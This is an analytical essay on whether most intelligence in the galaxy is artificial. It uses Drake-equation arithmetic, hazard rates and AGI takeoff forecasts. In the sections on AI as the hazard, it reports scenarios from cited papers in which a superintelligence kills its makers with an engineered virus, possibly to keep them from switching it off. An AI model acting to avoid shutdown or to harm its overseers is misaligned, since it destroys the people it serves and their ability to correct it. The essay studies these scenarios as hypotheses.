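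The low end of the range should be taken seriously because Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, suggests that AI ends both its makers and the machines within 100 to 200 years of the start of radio. If so, a T of 135 years leaves M at 65 years or less and gives biology at least two thirds of the total.

Calculating from a single value of M is risky when the range is this wide. Sandberg and colleagues show why with a toy example in which nine unknown factors, each between 0 and 0.2, are multiplied to give the chance of a civilization at each star. Setting every factor to its average of 0.1 gives 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, which makes an empty galaxy almost impossible. If each factor instead varies over its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

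The share can also be averaged over uncertainty in M. If M is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range from 100 years to 10 billion years, the expected biological share is 5.3% when T is 165 years and 4.6% when T is 135. More than four fifths of the 5.3% comes from the one-in-eight chance that M is below 1,000 years. Finding out whether machine civilizations fail early would therefore improve the estimate more than refining the date of AGI.

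### A few very old civilizations

That average treats M as one unknown number that is the same everywhere. Lifetimes more likely differ from one civilization to the next, and then the arithmetic changes. If civilizations arise at a steady rate, the number in existence at any moment is that rate multiplied by their mean lifetime. For example, if one arises every thousand years and they last 10,000 years on average, about ten exist at a time. The biological share of a whole population is therefore:

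biological share = mean biological phase ÷ (mean biological phase + mean machine phase)

A civilization that never builds AI counts as zero in the mean machine phase.

If M varies between civilizations from 100 years to 10 billion, with each tenfold range equally common, the largest values raise its mean to 543 million years, and the biological share is about one in 3.3 million. The share was 5.3% when the same distribution represented uncertainty about a single value of M.

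Extreme cases on the biological side matter just as much. Suppose 1% of civilizations never build AI and stay biological for a million years. They contribute 10,000 years to the mean biological phase, while the other 99% contribute 163 years if their T is 165 years. Cutting that T to 135 years lowers the mean by 0.3%, from 10,163 years to 10,134.

| M in years | Biological share if every civilization builds AI | Biological share with 1% holdouts |
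|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 51% |
| 1 million | 0.0165% | 1.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.0000165% | 0.001% |

The table uses a T of 165 years, and using 135 instead changes the last column by less than 0.1 percentage points. But including the holdouts changes the biological share from a small minority to a large majority when M is 1,000 years. The holdouts have more biological years than all other civilizations combined unless they are rarer than about one civilization in 6,000.

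The 1% figure is illustrative, and it is hard to imagine a species going without thinking machines for a million years. If the holdouts lasted only 10,000 years, they would add 100 years to the mean, and the change in T would lower the mean by 11%. The date of AGI therefore regains some importance if one is confident that no species holds out for very long, but AGI forecasts for Earth are not evidence about how long other species hold out.

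Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020) calculate in *Contact Inequality* how strongly astronomers' detections are biased towards long-lived intelligences. They assume that the chance of detecting an intelligence is proportional to its lifetime. They compare the galaxy to an old forest, where trees that reach a thousand years may be only 1% of all the trees that ever sprout but 10% of those standing at any one time, because the others die much sooner.

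Their model gives civilizations a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of destruction in any year doesn't depend on how long a civilization has survived. Lifetimes then follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones. Weighting that distribution by lifetime doubles the mean, so if civilizations last 1,000 years on average, the detected ones average 2,000. In one version of the model, the oldest 1% are four times as common among first contacts as among all civilizations.

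Kipping and colleagues also calculate that first contact will probably be with an older intelligence if the longest mean lifetime one is willing to consider for civilizations is more than about 2.7 times humanity's present age as a detectable civilization. If that age is taken as 131 years of radio, the upper limit only has to exceed about 350 years. Wright (2021) points out in *SETI in 2020* that we should still expect an older partner even if most technological species die young.

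But the weighting favors any civilization that lasts, including a holdout that stays biological. In the example with 1% holdouts and machines that survive for 1,000 years, a typical detection would be a very old biological civilization. The thesis also depends on the claim that the oldest civilizations are machines, which sampling cannot establish.

Balbi and Ćirković (2021) reach a more extreme result by simulation in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*. A technosignature is any sign of technology detectable from afar, such as a radio beacon or industrial pollution. They placed a million technosignatures at random within 1,000 light-years of Earth and across galactic history, with durations of up to a billion years, and kept those whose signals would be reaching Earth now. Nearly all of those they kept last a million years or more, and their median age is over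 100 million years.

Short-lived signs have to be extremely common for one of them to coincide with the present. For a single sign to be detectable within that distance today, about ten million must have appeared over the galaxy's history if each lasts 1,000 years, but only ten if each lasts a billion years. A few long-lived exceptions can therefore account for all the detections even when the average civilization is short-lived.

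Balbi and Ćirković suggest how such exceptions might arise. In their simulation, the hazard rate rises for the first 1,000 years, stays level until 10,000 years and then falls. The median lifetime is only about 800 years, yet more than 1% of cases last over a million years. They mention the transition from organic to artificial life as one possible cause of the fall in hazard. Supporters of the post-biological thesis believe something similar, but the simulation assumes it, and persistent artifacts would have the same effect. A beacon can outlast its builders, as the pyramids did, so an ancient technosignature need not come from a surviving civilization, whether biological or artificial.

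A short phase can also account for most detections if it is bright enough. In *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, Kipping (2025) argues that the first civilization astronomers detect may be an unusually loud one, possibly in its last days. A source 100 times as bright is visible 10 times as far away, so it can be seen across 1,000 times the volume of space. If civilizations spend a millionth of their existence in a loud phase, loud civilizations make up most detections once they are more than 10,000 times as bright as the rest. Naked-eye stars show the same bias, since about a third are giants although fewer than 1% of all stars are. This bias affects which civilizations people would find first but doesn't change each type's share of the civilizations that exist.

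### Two Drake equations side by side

*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (De Visscher, 2020) is the most direct attempt to calculate the balance between artificial and biological intelligence. De Visscher runs a separate Drake equation for each kind, drawing values for the uncertain factors from wide ranges at least 100,000 times. The two equations share the factors for stars, planets, life and intelligence, but differ in two others.

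One difference is the chance of arising at all. In De Visscher's model, an intelligent species has a 1% to 100% chance of learning to communicate across interstellar space, with a median of 10%. Building an AI that can do the same requires passing a second filter, which De Visscher assumes is equally severe, so in the median case only one communicating species in ten builds such an AI. The other difference is lifetime. Both kinds of civilization can last from 100 years to 10 billion years, but the base-case median is 1,000 years for biological civilizations and a million years for artificial ones.

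| Scenario | Median number in the galaxy, biological | Median number in the galaxy, artificial | Chance that AI dominates the galaxy | Chance that biology does | Chance of neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.46 | 0.68 | 48.2% | 15.7% | 36.1% |
| Both kinds have a median lifetime of a million years | 68 | 0.68 | 48.0% | 29.1% | 22.9% |
| Artificial median raised to 100 million years | 0.46 | 103 | 75.0% | 3.4% | 21.6% |

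In the second row, AI is still the likelier kind to dominate, even though biological civilizations outnumber artificial ones a hundred to one. This follows from De Visscher's starting rule that AI "dominates" a galaxy whenever the expected number of artificial civilizations there exceeds one, however many biological civilizations share it. The justification is that machines would spread between the stars far faster than living things. That may be true, but it means the 48% is the chance that the galaxy contains AI at all, and readers who doubt that machines would spread have no reason to treat it as the chance of an AI majority. Wright summarizes the paper as arguing that artificial intelligences should outnumber biological ones, but the base case barely supports this and the second scenario contradicts it.

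The rule gives AI a 99.5% chance of dominance when applied to the observable universe. It counts AI as dominant there if the expected number of artificial civilizations is at least one, even though a single civilization could not have reached most of the universe's billions of galaxies.

De Visscher's model has no separate term for T, but its scenarios suggest that changing T could have little effect. The median biological lifetime in the second scenario is a thousand times as long as in the base case, yet the chance of AI dominance differs by only 0.2 points, which is within the simulation's noise and is expected given the rule. The chance that biology dominates changes more, from 29.1% with the longer lifetime to 15.7% with the shorter one, but those lifetimes differ by a factor of a thousand, while recent forecasts change T by a factor of only 1.22. By contrast, making machine lifetimes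 a hundred times as long raises the chance of AI dominance from 48% to 75%.

### What one planet can show

Better forecasts narrow the estimate of Earth's T, but they don't show how much T varies between planets, because Earth is the only planet in the sample.

In one hypothetical galaxy, every species takes between 100 and 200 years to get from radio to AGI. In a second, half of them do and the other half take 50,000 years, perhaps because they live under stable governments that distrust new machines. The mean interval T is about 150 years in the first galaxy and about 25,000 in the second. Finding one fast species favors the first galaxy by two to one, because a species is certain to be fast there and has a 50% chance of being fast in the second. That ratio is the same whether the species took 165 years or 135, so it doesn't change when revised forecasts slightly shorten humanity's interval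 within the fast range.

There are reasons to expect a wide spread. In *Blink and you'll miss it*, Garrett (2025) expects the pace of technological progress to differ greatly across the galaxy, depending on biology, culture, the design of AI systems and decisions to limit development. In the paper's examples, technology doubles every 100 years at the slowest and every 5 years at the fastest.

One planet is even less informative about lifetimes than about T, because humanity's own lifetime is unfinished and all anyone knows is that it is longer than humanity's present age. Kipping and colleagues start with as few assumptions as possible and add only this fact. They find that the most probable mean lifetime for civilizations is twice humanity's present age. But the average over all possible values is about a third of whatever ceiling the researcher chose at the start, which is roughly 10,000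 years for a ceiling of 30,000 years and roughly a billion years for a ceiling of 3 billion.

A common way around the problem is to assume that Earth is typical. Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, argue that this assumption is much weaker for time than for space. The universe looks the same everywhere on large scales, so Earth can be compared with a well-defined average place, but the universe keeps changing, so there is no average time. For example, the share of a galaxy's ordinary matter that is still gas starts at 100% and eventually sinks toward zero, so its average over all time depends on the end date chosen. They argue that "typical" has no clear meaning without a specified comparison group, such as civilizations that exist today or those that arise during the Sun's lifetime. They do not conclude that humanity is unusual.

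One argument for the thesis depends entirely on treating the present as a random draw from some set of years, which Ćirković and Balbi reject. In the example with 1% holdouts, only 1.6% of all biological years fall within the first 165 years after radio, and humans live in one of those years. If the present were a random draw from all biological years, this early position would be surprising and would count as evidence that long-lived holdouts are rare. The argument would work equally well with a T of 135 or 165 years.

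### Whether AGI is possible at all

Supporters of the post-biological thesis can reasonably reply that AGI forecasts matter for a different reason. The thesis fails if nobody can build a thinking machine, and the progress behind the recent forecasts makes it much harder to believe that nobody can.

Gale, Wandel and Hill (2019) made this kind of argument in *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology*, before the recent forecasts. They cited AlphaGo, a program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone and found strategies its programmers had not known. They concluded that machines would eventually overtake people, and that older civilizations elsewhere might have passed that point long ago. Winning board games was weak evidence for such a broad conclusion,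 but the evidence is far stronger now that AI does research-level mathematics and much of the programming at leading AI companies.

Evidence that AGI is possible also generalizes to other planets better than the date of its arrival on Earth. How long humans took to get from radio to AGI depends on wars, budgets and the order in which they happened to invent things. But the laws of physics are the same on every planet, so one working example on Earth would show that AGI is physically possible throughout the galaxy.

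The effect can be much larger than a factor of 1.22. Suppose someone is sure that machines would vastly outlast their makers, but gives only a 50% chance that AGI is possible. That person's odds that most minds are artificial are 1 to 1. If progress in AI raises that chance to 95%, the odds become 19 to 1.

The median date of a forecast is a poor measure of confidence that AGI will ever arrive. A forecaster who gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 and otherwise expects it never to arrive has an earlier median than one who is 95% sure that it will arrive between 2050 and 2080, but the second forecast gives the thesis more support. A better measure is the probability that AGI ever arrives or, since few surveys include that question, the probability that it arrives this century.

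By that measure, the forecasts of the 2020s have moved less than headlines suggest. In a loose comparison between superforecasters in 2022 and 2026, the estimated chance of AGI by 2100 rose only from 74.8% to 80%, which raises the odds from about 3 to 1 to 4 to 1, a factor of 1.35. The increase would be larger for skeptics, such as the people at the 2006 conference who answered "never".

Proof that AGI is feasible also wouldn't show that other species build it. De Visscher's second filter covers both whether AGI is feasible and whether a species builds it, and humans can learn about feasibility on Earth. If AGI is easy for any species with computers, the fraction that builds it could be close to 100% instead of the model's median of 10%, and artificial civilizations would be about ten times as common. But a species that could build AGI might still decide not to. Proof that a thinking machine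 can exist also wouldn't show whether it lasts for a century or a billion years.

### Counting minds instead of civilizations

All of these shares are fractions of civilizations or of years of civilization. The claim that most intelligence is artificial could also mean that most minds are artificial, and counting minds can give a completely different share.

Suppose a biological civilization has a steady population of 8 billion people for 165 years, for a total of 1.32 trillion mind-years (years of individual life). If its successor is a single integrated machine that survives for a million years, the machine adds one million mind-years. The artificial phase then makes up more than 99.9% of the combined history but less than one part in a million of the mind-years. For most mind-years to be artificial, the successor would need to average more than 1.32 million minds over the same million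 years. Reducing T from 165 to 135 years lowers that threshold to 1.08 million, a factor of 1.22.

Nobody knows whether machine civilizations would contain one mind or trillions. Software is easy to copy, which suggests very large numbers. But De Visscher expects that artificial intelligences from different planets would tend to merge when they met, because each would gain most that way. If that happened often, the number of machine minds could shrink while machine intelligence spread across the galaxy.

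It is also unclear what to count as a mind. A thousand identical copies of one program might be a thousand minds or one mind running in a thousand places, and the question is harder if the copies constantly share their memories. Ćirković and Bradbury say it makes little difference to their analysis whether advanced civilizations are computers or merely have them. It matters for a count of minds, however, because a population that uses powerful computers as tools may still consist entirely of living creatures.

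Some people would count only conscious minds. In Scientific American, Rees and Livio ask whether machines might have superhuman abilities but no inner life, and reject the view that the question is just about words. If the machines felt nothing, Rees and Livio would not value their experiences as they value those of humans, and would find a future without people bleak. If no machine were conscious, every conscious mind would be biological whatever the values of T and M, even in a universe full of artificial intelligence.

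## Survival and detectability before and after AI

A species that destroys itself 120 years after its first radio transmission may never have a machine phase. This gives a shorter T one direct way to help the post-biological thesis, because a species that builds AGI sooner has fewer years in which to be destroyed first. If the hazard rate *h* is constant, the chance of surviving T years is:

survival = *e*^(−*h*T)

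| Hazard rate per year | Survival if T = 165 | Survival if T = 135 | Increase in species that reach AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 1.003-fold |
| 0.1% | 85% | 87% | 1.03-fold |
| 1% | 19% | 26% | 1.35-fold |
| 5% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 4.5-fold |

At an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the gain is small compared with the factor of 1.22 from the shorter biological phase. At 1% a year, the gain is larger, but about three quarters of species still die out before AGI.

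The two gains overlap, because a high hazard rate also cuts short the biological phases of the species that die. If every survivor builds AGI and its machines last M years on average, the odds in favor of machines across the whole population are:

odds = M × *h* ÷ (*e*^(*h*T) − 1)

Shortening the biological technological phase (T) from 165 years to 135 multiplies the odds of surviving it by 1.24 at an annual hazard rate of 0.1% and by 1.47 at 1%. This applies to species on other planets only if they also build AGI sooner, and we cannot infer this from forecasts for Earth.

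### Why the hazard rate probably rises

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) calculates a hazard rate from two numbers. E is the number of people, groups or states able to end civilization, and P is the chance per year that a given one of them does so. The chance that civilization survives *y* years is (1 − P)^(E × *y*). When P is small, the hazard rate is close to E × P per year, and the median lifetime is about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years.

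Sotos puts E at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilization to have a median lifetime of 1,000 years, each leader's chance of ending it must then be no more than 0.035% per year. Biotechnology could raise E enormously, because an engineered microbe spreads by itself, without an arsenal to deliver it. To gauge how many people have relevant skills, Sotos counted people who had published papers on genetic techniques over eight years and found about 180,000 names on five or more.

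If 10,000 people (E) could end civilization and each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year (P) of doing it, the annual hazard rate would be 0.1%. If all 180,000 could, it would be 1.8% and the median lifetime would be 39 years. Sotos acknowledges that far fewer than 180,000 people engineer organisms, and nobody has measured P. Good defenses would also lower E.

Whatever the true values, E has changed over time, since nobody could have ended civilization in 1895. Sotos's main model keeps E fixed for simplicity, but in a variant where E grows by 1% a year, a median lifetime of 600 years shrinks to less than 200.

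The date of AGI matters more if the hazard rises over time, because an earlier date removes the most dangerous years. Suppose the hazard is zero until 1945, 0.07% a year until 2030 and 1% a year after that. The chance of surviving from 1895 to AGI is then 70% if AGI arrives in 2060 and 94% if it arrives in 2030. With a constant hazard and the same total risk up to 2060, the earlier date would raise survival only from 70% to 75%.

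This example assumes that the dangerous technology arrives on the same date in both cases. If the progress that makes AGI arrive sooner also helps people design pathogens, the dangerous years start earlier too and much of the benefit disappears. The hazard may also continue after AGI. Sotos suggests that malware could destroy a civilization of networked machines, perhaps quite easily, since designed software probably varies less than living things do.

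Sotos also counts a civilization as dead once it can no longer communicate between stars. A species that lost its industry and rebuilt it a few centuries later would reach AGI late, so its T would be long, but it could still have a machine phase.

Humanity has already survived the first 131 years of T, so only the remaining years carry risk. There are 34 of these if AGI arrives in 2060 and four if it arrives in 2030. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of reaching AGI is 71% for 2060 and 96% for 2030, and the ratio between them is still 1.35.

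Humanity's survival so far is only weak evidence that the hazard is low. A species has a 27% chance of surviving 131 years at an annual hazard of 1%, compared with 88% at 0.1%. Only survivors can make this comparison, so even that difference may be weaker evidence than it seems.

### AI as the hazard

So far, building AGI has counted as reaching safety, but Garrett's 2024 paper treats it as the main danger. Garrett assumes that other technological civilizations arise in the galaxy and that all of them develop AI and later superintelligence.

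The danger begins before AI is superintelligent, when rival groups turn it into weapons. AI makes decisions so fast that a conflict could escalate far beyond what anyone intended, perhaps into nuclear war. A superintelligence would probably no longer need its makers, who use energy and space, and it could kill them with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that people could save themselves by merging with machines, because living bodies need complicated maintenance and would offer an AI little in return.

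Settling several planets would make a species safer. If AI destroyed the people on one planet, those on another could learn from the failure, and isolated outposts could test new systems. But Garrett expects settlement to take too long. Developing AI is largely a problem of computation, which AI can help to solve, while space travel is limited by energy, materials and a harsh environment. Superintelligence could be a few decades away, whereas a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades or centuries. If the same is true everywhere, almost every civilization develops superintelligence while it still lives on only one planet. Garrett concludes that L, the length of time a civilization is detectable, is typically 100 to 200 years.

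With optimistic values for its other terms, the Drake equation gives about 0.01 × L civilizations in the galaxy at any time. Garrett's L therefore implies one or two civilizations, which fits the failure to find any signals.

That fit is weak evidence that AI is responsible. Garrett notes that biologists often put the chances of life and intelligence many orders of magnitude lower than astronomers do. If only one suitable planet in a billion produced a technological civilization, the galaxy would average 0.1 civilizations even if L were a billion years. Radio searches would then find nothing, whether or not AI was dangerous.

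If Garrett is right about the danger, an earlier AGI could do harm by lengthening the time people face that danger on a single planet. If people could build self-sustaining settlements off Earth by 2150, for example, AGI in 2060 would leave them exposed for 90 years, and AGI in 2030 for 120. The real difference may be smaller, since Garrett also expects AI to be a key tool for getting people off the planet.

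Whether a shorter T helps on balance depends on how much it lowers the chance that machines survive this period. Suppose the chance is 50% when T is 165 years. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a drop to 48.5% when T is 135 would cancel the gain in survival before AGI. At 1% a year, the chance would have to drop to 37%. Nobody can estimate this chance to within 1.5 percentage points, so if the hazard before AGI is low, it is unclear whether earlier AGI produces more or fewer surviving machine civilizations.

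### Whether the machines die too

Garrett's argument covers disasters with very different consequences for the thesis.

| Outcome | Example | Machine phase |
|---|---|---|
| Makers and AI both perish | AI weapons set off a nuclear war | Very short or none |
| AI survives alone | A superintelligence releases a deadly virus | Potentially very long |
| Both survive | Makers and AI settle other planets | Potentially very long |

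The thesis depends on machines surviving, so human extinction would count against it only if the machines died too. If a superintelligence killed everyone and then lasted a million years, Earth would be another example of a mostly artificial history.

Garrett acknowledges that a post-biological civilization would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. He answers that astronomers see no civilizations spanning many stars or whole galaxies, so such civilizations must be very rare or absent. Paul Gilster objects on Centauri Dreams that Garrett's 100 to 200 years may apply to the biological makers, but the machines that replace them should also be visible. He also questions Garrett's view that every civilization will probably misjudge AI, because it is based only on humans.

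The objection is older than Garrett's paper. The economist Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops almost all matter in the universe from becoming lasting, expanding life. The post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* quotes Hanson's remark that the filter cannot be a hostile superintelligence, because that should be visible. It concludes that people who consider hostile AI the greatest danger to civilizations like ours should expect few such civilizations to have existed.

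A commenter replied that machines might spread at nearly the speed of light. At 99.9% of that speed, they would reach the far side of a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide only about 100 years after the first light that could warn anyone there. Most young species would therefore see an empty sky until the machines arrived. But other commenters pointed out that some civilizations could be hundreds of millions of years older than ours. Their machines should have reached Earth long ago, and their speed doesn't explain why they haven't.

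Rees and Livio suggested in Scientific American that AI need not be aggressive or expansionist, since natural selection would not shape it. In *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, Craig Walton finds it unlikely that an AI would be aggressive enough to kill its makers and then never expand. He adds that natural selection would act on machines once they began to copy themselves across the galaxy. Signals between distant copies take thousands of years, so the copies could not stay identical, and those better at spreading would become more common.

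The first part of Walton's objection is less convincing for a single AI. It might kill its makers only to keep them from switching it off, and have no further goals. But the same would have to be true of every AI in the galaxy. Walton concludes that AI can explain the silence only if it destroys itself along with its makers. He prefers the explanation that humanity is the first species in the galaxy to get this far.

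A disaster is more likely to destroy both a species and its AI if it strikes early. Early AI systems depend on people to run power stations and make chips, so a war that killed the people could also end the machines. Later systems might not need people. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that a disaster cannot explain why we see no signs of alien civilizations if it strikes after a species has built self-replicating probes, because the probes would carry on.

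Ivliev (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that the crucial point comes when AI can run, repair and extend off-planet industry with little biological help. Ivliev guesses that humans are 50 to 200 years from this point. Machines might be able to survive their makers' extinction sooner, by running the industry on Earth.

*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) proposes a slower way for a species and its machines to disappear. Contraception shrinks the population until the species dies out, and its machines, which were only ever tools, then stop working. Dougan infers from the absence of machines colonizing the galaxy that machines never become conscious. But a factory that mines its own metal and repairs itself would keep running whether or not it was conscious, so the argument holds only if machines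 never become able to maintain themselves.

The shared disaster would defeat the thesis only if it were almost universal. Suppose 99% of the species that build AI die with it immediately, while the machines of the other 1% last a million years. The average machine phase is still 10,000 years. If T is 165 years, about 98% of these civilizations' combined years are artificial. Biological years would outnumber artificial ones only if fewer than about one AI in 6,000 survived.

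### Garrett's detection window

Garrett's 2025 paper suggests that advanced civilizations may be common and long-lived, but that we haven't detected them because their technology soon becomes unrecognizable to human astronomers.

In the model, a civilization's technological level K grows exponentially at a rate α. Below a level K_min its signals are too weak to detect, and above K_max it uses methods that people do not know how to look for. The time it takes to pass from one level to the other is the detection window:

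window = (1 ÷ α) × ln(K_max ÷ K_min)

Garrett assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete. That is about 20 doublings, so this period lasts about 20 times the technology's doubling time.

| Doubling time | α per year | Detection window |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.007 | About 2,000 years |
| 25 years | 0.03 | About 500 years |
| 5 years | 0.14 | About 100 years |
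| 1 year, for a post-biological civilization | 0.7 | About 20 years |

The millionfold figure is a guess, but raising it to 10^15 makes the window only 2.5 times as long, whereas cutting the doubling time from 25 years to one makes it 25 times shorter.

The assumption of steady exponential growth matters more. Individual technologies usually improve quickly and then level off. Garrett argues that new technologies keep total progress going, and that AI will speed up all of them, but admits that a plateau in total progress would widen the window. A ban on some technologies or the cost of replacing old infrastructure could cause such a plateau.

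In the model, technology also becomes harder to detect as it improves. Radio on Earth offers some support, since in less than 50 years a few powerful transmitters broadcasting in all directions have given way to billions of weak devices with more directional signals. But any civilization that uses a large share of a star's output must release waste heat, however advanced its machines are. Garrett therefore recommends looking for waste heat and giant structures as well as radio signals. An advanced AI might also build better beacons instead of abandoning them.

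Heise's *Extraterrestrial Civilizations' Communication Undetectable for Too Short a Time?* calls this theory considerably more optimistic than Garrett's earlier one and notes that nobody can currently confirm or falsify either. The two theories have opposite implications for the post-biological thesis. Machines are rare if nearly all civilizations and their AI die out, but they could account for almost all intelligence if civilizations instead advance beyond what human telescopes can detect.

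### Artificial minds and biological signals

In Garrett's model, most detections can be of biological species even when most intelligence in the galaxy is artificial. Suppose a species becomes detectable with its first radio transmissions, its technology doubles every 25 years until AGI and every year afterwards, and it becomes undetectable after 20 doublings. If T is 135 years, 5.4 doublings happen before AGI and the other 14.6 take less than 15 years. The species is then detectable for about 150 years and biological for 90% of that time, even if its machines last a billion years.

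With a T of 165 years, the biological part would be 92% of the detectable period. An earlier AGI therefore makes a detection slightly more likely to be of artificial intelligence, but it also shortens the detectable period from about 178 years to 150. In such a galaxy, most intelligence would be artificial, as Dick argues, but a telescope would be more likely to find biological intelligence, contrary to Shostak.

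A few exceptions could reverse this result. If one machine civilization in a thousand left a beacon that ran for a million years, the average detectable machine phase would grow by 1,000 years, and 88% of detectable years would fall in machine phases. Differences in the pace of progress have the opposite effect. Garrett points out that searches favor civilizations whose technology grows slowly, since a civilization detectable for 2,000 years is 100 times as likely to be detectable now as one detectable for 20. Those civilizations may well be the ones that never built a self-improving AI.

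Machines might also be common but hard to detect. De Visscher suggests that artificial intelligences would use energy so efficiently that none of their messages would reach Earth, though they would not bother to hide from humans. Ivliev expects them to spread through small probes, because backups around other stars protect a civilization's knowledge with few resources. A 10-kilogram probe traveling at 1% of the speed of light carries 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy and could cover 100 light-years in 10,000 years. Ivliev reports that a survey using infrared satellite data found no galaxy obviously dominated by waste heat. This is evidence against large, wasteful machine civilizations, but little evidence against such probes.

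If quiet machines are old and widespread, some should have reached the solar system, so their apparent absence still needs explaining. Ivliev thinks the simplest explanation is that no civilization within reach ever got that far. That conclusion is provisional because hardly anyone has searched the Moon, the asteroids and other places where a small probe could lie undisturbed for millions of years.

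Kipping says the first civilization astronomers find will probably be an unusually loud one. If he is right, the easiest civilization to notice might be one that is dying, since he says the brightest event humanity could produce is a global nuclear war. If the AI-driven war in Garrett's 2024 paper were bright enough, astronomers might discover a civilization as the war destroyed both its AI and the beings who built it.

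The age of a signal would not show whether biological beings or AI made it, since technology can outlast its builders. Balbi and Ćirković note that the Voyager probes might last for millions of years even if humanity does not. An alien astronomer who found one would have evidence of a biological species, however old the probe was.

*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (Balbi and Grimaldi, 2024) finds that the first technosignature detected need not be very long-lived if a technosignature's remaining life expectancy is roughly proportional to its age. Suppose every technosignature lasts at least 100 years, and from then on its expected remaining life equals its age. A few would survive for an extremely long time, but short-lived ones would be so much more common that half of those detectable at any moment would last less than 200 years in total. Many of these could come from species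 that have not yet built AI.

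## How long AI and its biological makers coexist

The coexistence window, C, starts when AGI arrives and ends when its makers' technological civilization ends. An AGI forecast estimates only the start. An earlier arrival changes the end date only if the two dates are linked.

In one row of the table, AGI arrives in 2060 and humanity's technological civilization ends in 2100. The other rows move AGI's arrival up to 2030 and differ in what happens to the end date. All the dates in the table are illustrations, not forecasts.

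| Case | AGI | End of biological civilization | C in years | First radio to the end (T + C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2060 | 2100 | 40 | 205 |
| End date stays fixed | 2030 | 2100 | 70 | 205 |
| 40-year lag stays fixed | 2030 | 2070 | 40 | 175 |
| Replacement speeds up too | 2030 | 2040 | 10 | 145 |
| Makers never disappear | 2030 | None | No limit | No limit |

The last column gives the full length of humanity's biological technological phase. If the end date is fixed, AGI arriving 30 years sooner doesn't shorten that phase, but people share more of it with machines. C shrinks only if the end date moves earlier by more than 30 years.

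A fixed end date makes sense if something unrelated to AI, such as a natural pandemic, ends the civilization. A fixed lag after AGI makes sense if the steps that follow take equally long whenever they start. The 10-year case requires a cause that speeds up both AGI and whatever follows it.

An earlier AGI could also lengthen the lag, because it would have fewer chips, robots and power stations to work with. If the lag grew to 55 years, humanity's technological civilization would end in 2085. C would be longer than in the baseline, although the biological phase as a whole would be shorter.

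### How fast AI passes human ability

Forecasters have studied takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, more than any other part of this sequence. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, built an influential early model of it. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), he asks whether human-level AI will arrive suddenly or after years of AI that is nearly as capable. In his framework, as in Cotra's biological anchors, ability rises continuously with the computation used in training.

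Continuous progress can still be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* puts Davidson's central estimate at about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Most of that time falls before C begins, since an AI that can do a fifth of all jobs is not AGI. The estimate leaves about a year between AGI and superhuman AI and does not cover what happens to people afterwards.

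The AI Futures Model simulates the period from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. At the end of 2025, Lifland's version gave a 26% chance that this period would last less than one year and a 43% chance of less than three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

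In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues made very fast takeoffs less likely by adding a step that the model lacked, because a better algorithm has no effect until developers train a model with it. The November revision suggested a faster takeoff. AI Futures' median for TED-AI became July 2027, according to ronbodkin (2026) in *AI Takeoff*, only about five months after the filtered simulations' median for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland and colleagues also cite a newer, simpler model by Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software alone is enough to keep AI research accelerating.

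Forecasts depend a lot on how quickly AI acquires good research judgment. ronbodkin distinguishes predicting which small experiments will work at full scale, which gets quick feedback, from telling whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is hard to check. In the AI Futures Model, research judgment improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If the harder skill improves by only 0.5 standard deviations over the same amount of progress, ronbodkin's variant puts TED-AI in February 2029 instead of June 2027. That 20-month difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to make AI safe, but it is a small part of a 40-year window.

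The choice between the 40-year and 10-year cases depends partly on whether earlier AGI comes with faster takeoff, as it does in the AI Futures Model. One factor in the model's takeoff speed is how long each doubling of AI's boost to research takes compared with the last. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, five doublings take about 17 months. If each later one instead takes 20% longer, which was the median case for improvements in research judgment alone, they take about 45 months.

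In the first version of the model, 17% of simulations were at least as fast as the 70% case, compared with 35% of those in which AI could take over coding in 2027. The second share is higher because some of the same settings determine how much AI speeds up research both before and after that point.

This link is between two things forecasters are unsure about, so it matters why the AGI date changes. If the date moves earlier because AI research turns out easier to automate than people thought, as in November 2026, takeoff should be faster too. If it moves later because governments agree on a pause, the correlation gives no reason to expect a slower takeoff once the pause ends. Kokotajlo was unsure about the link. He suspected that a late AGI might take off extremely fast because so much computing power would have accumulated by then. In that case, earlier AGI would tend to make C longer.

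### What machines would still have to build

A superintelligence in a data center still needs electricity, spare parts and someone to install them. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI risk expect AGI very soon but think it will transform the physical world very slowly. She suggests measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology. If AI could automate all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics in 2028, the measure would be how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields then made in each calendar year.

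The answer could greatly change C. If machines need the equivalent of 200 years of such progress before they can do without people, that would take 100 years at twice the old pace and two years at 100 times the old pace.

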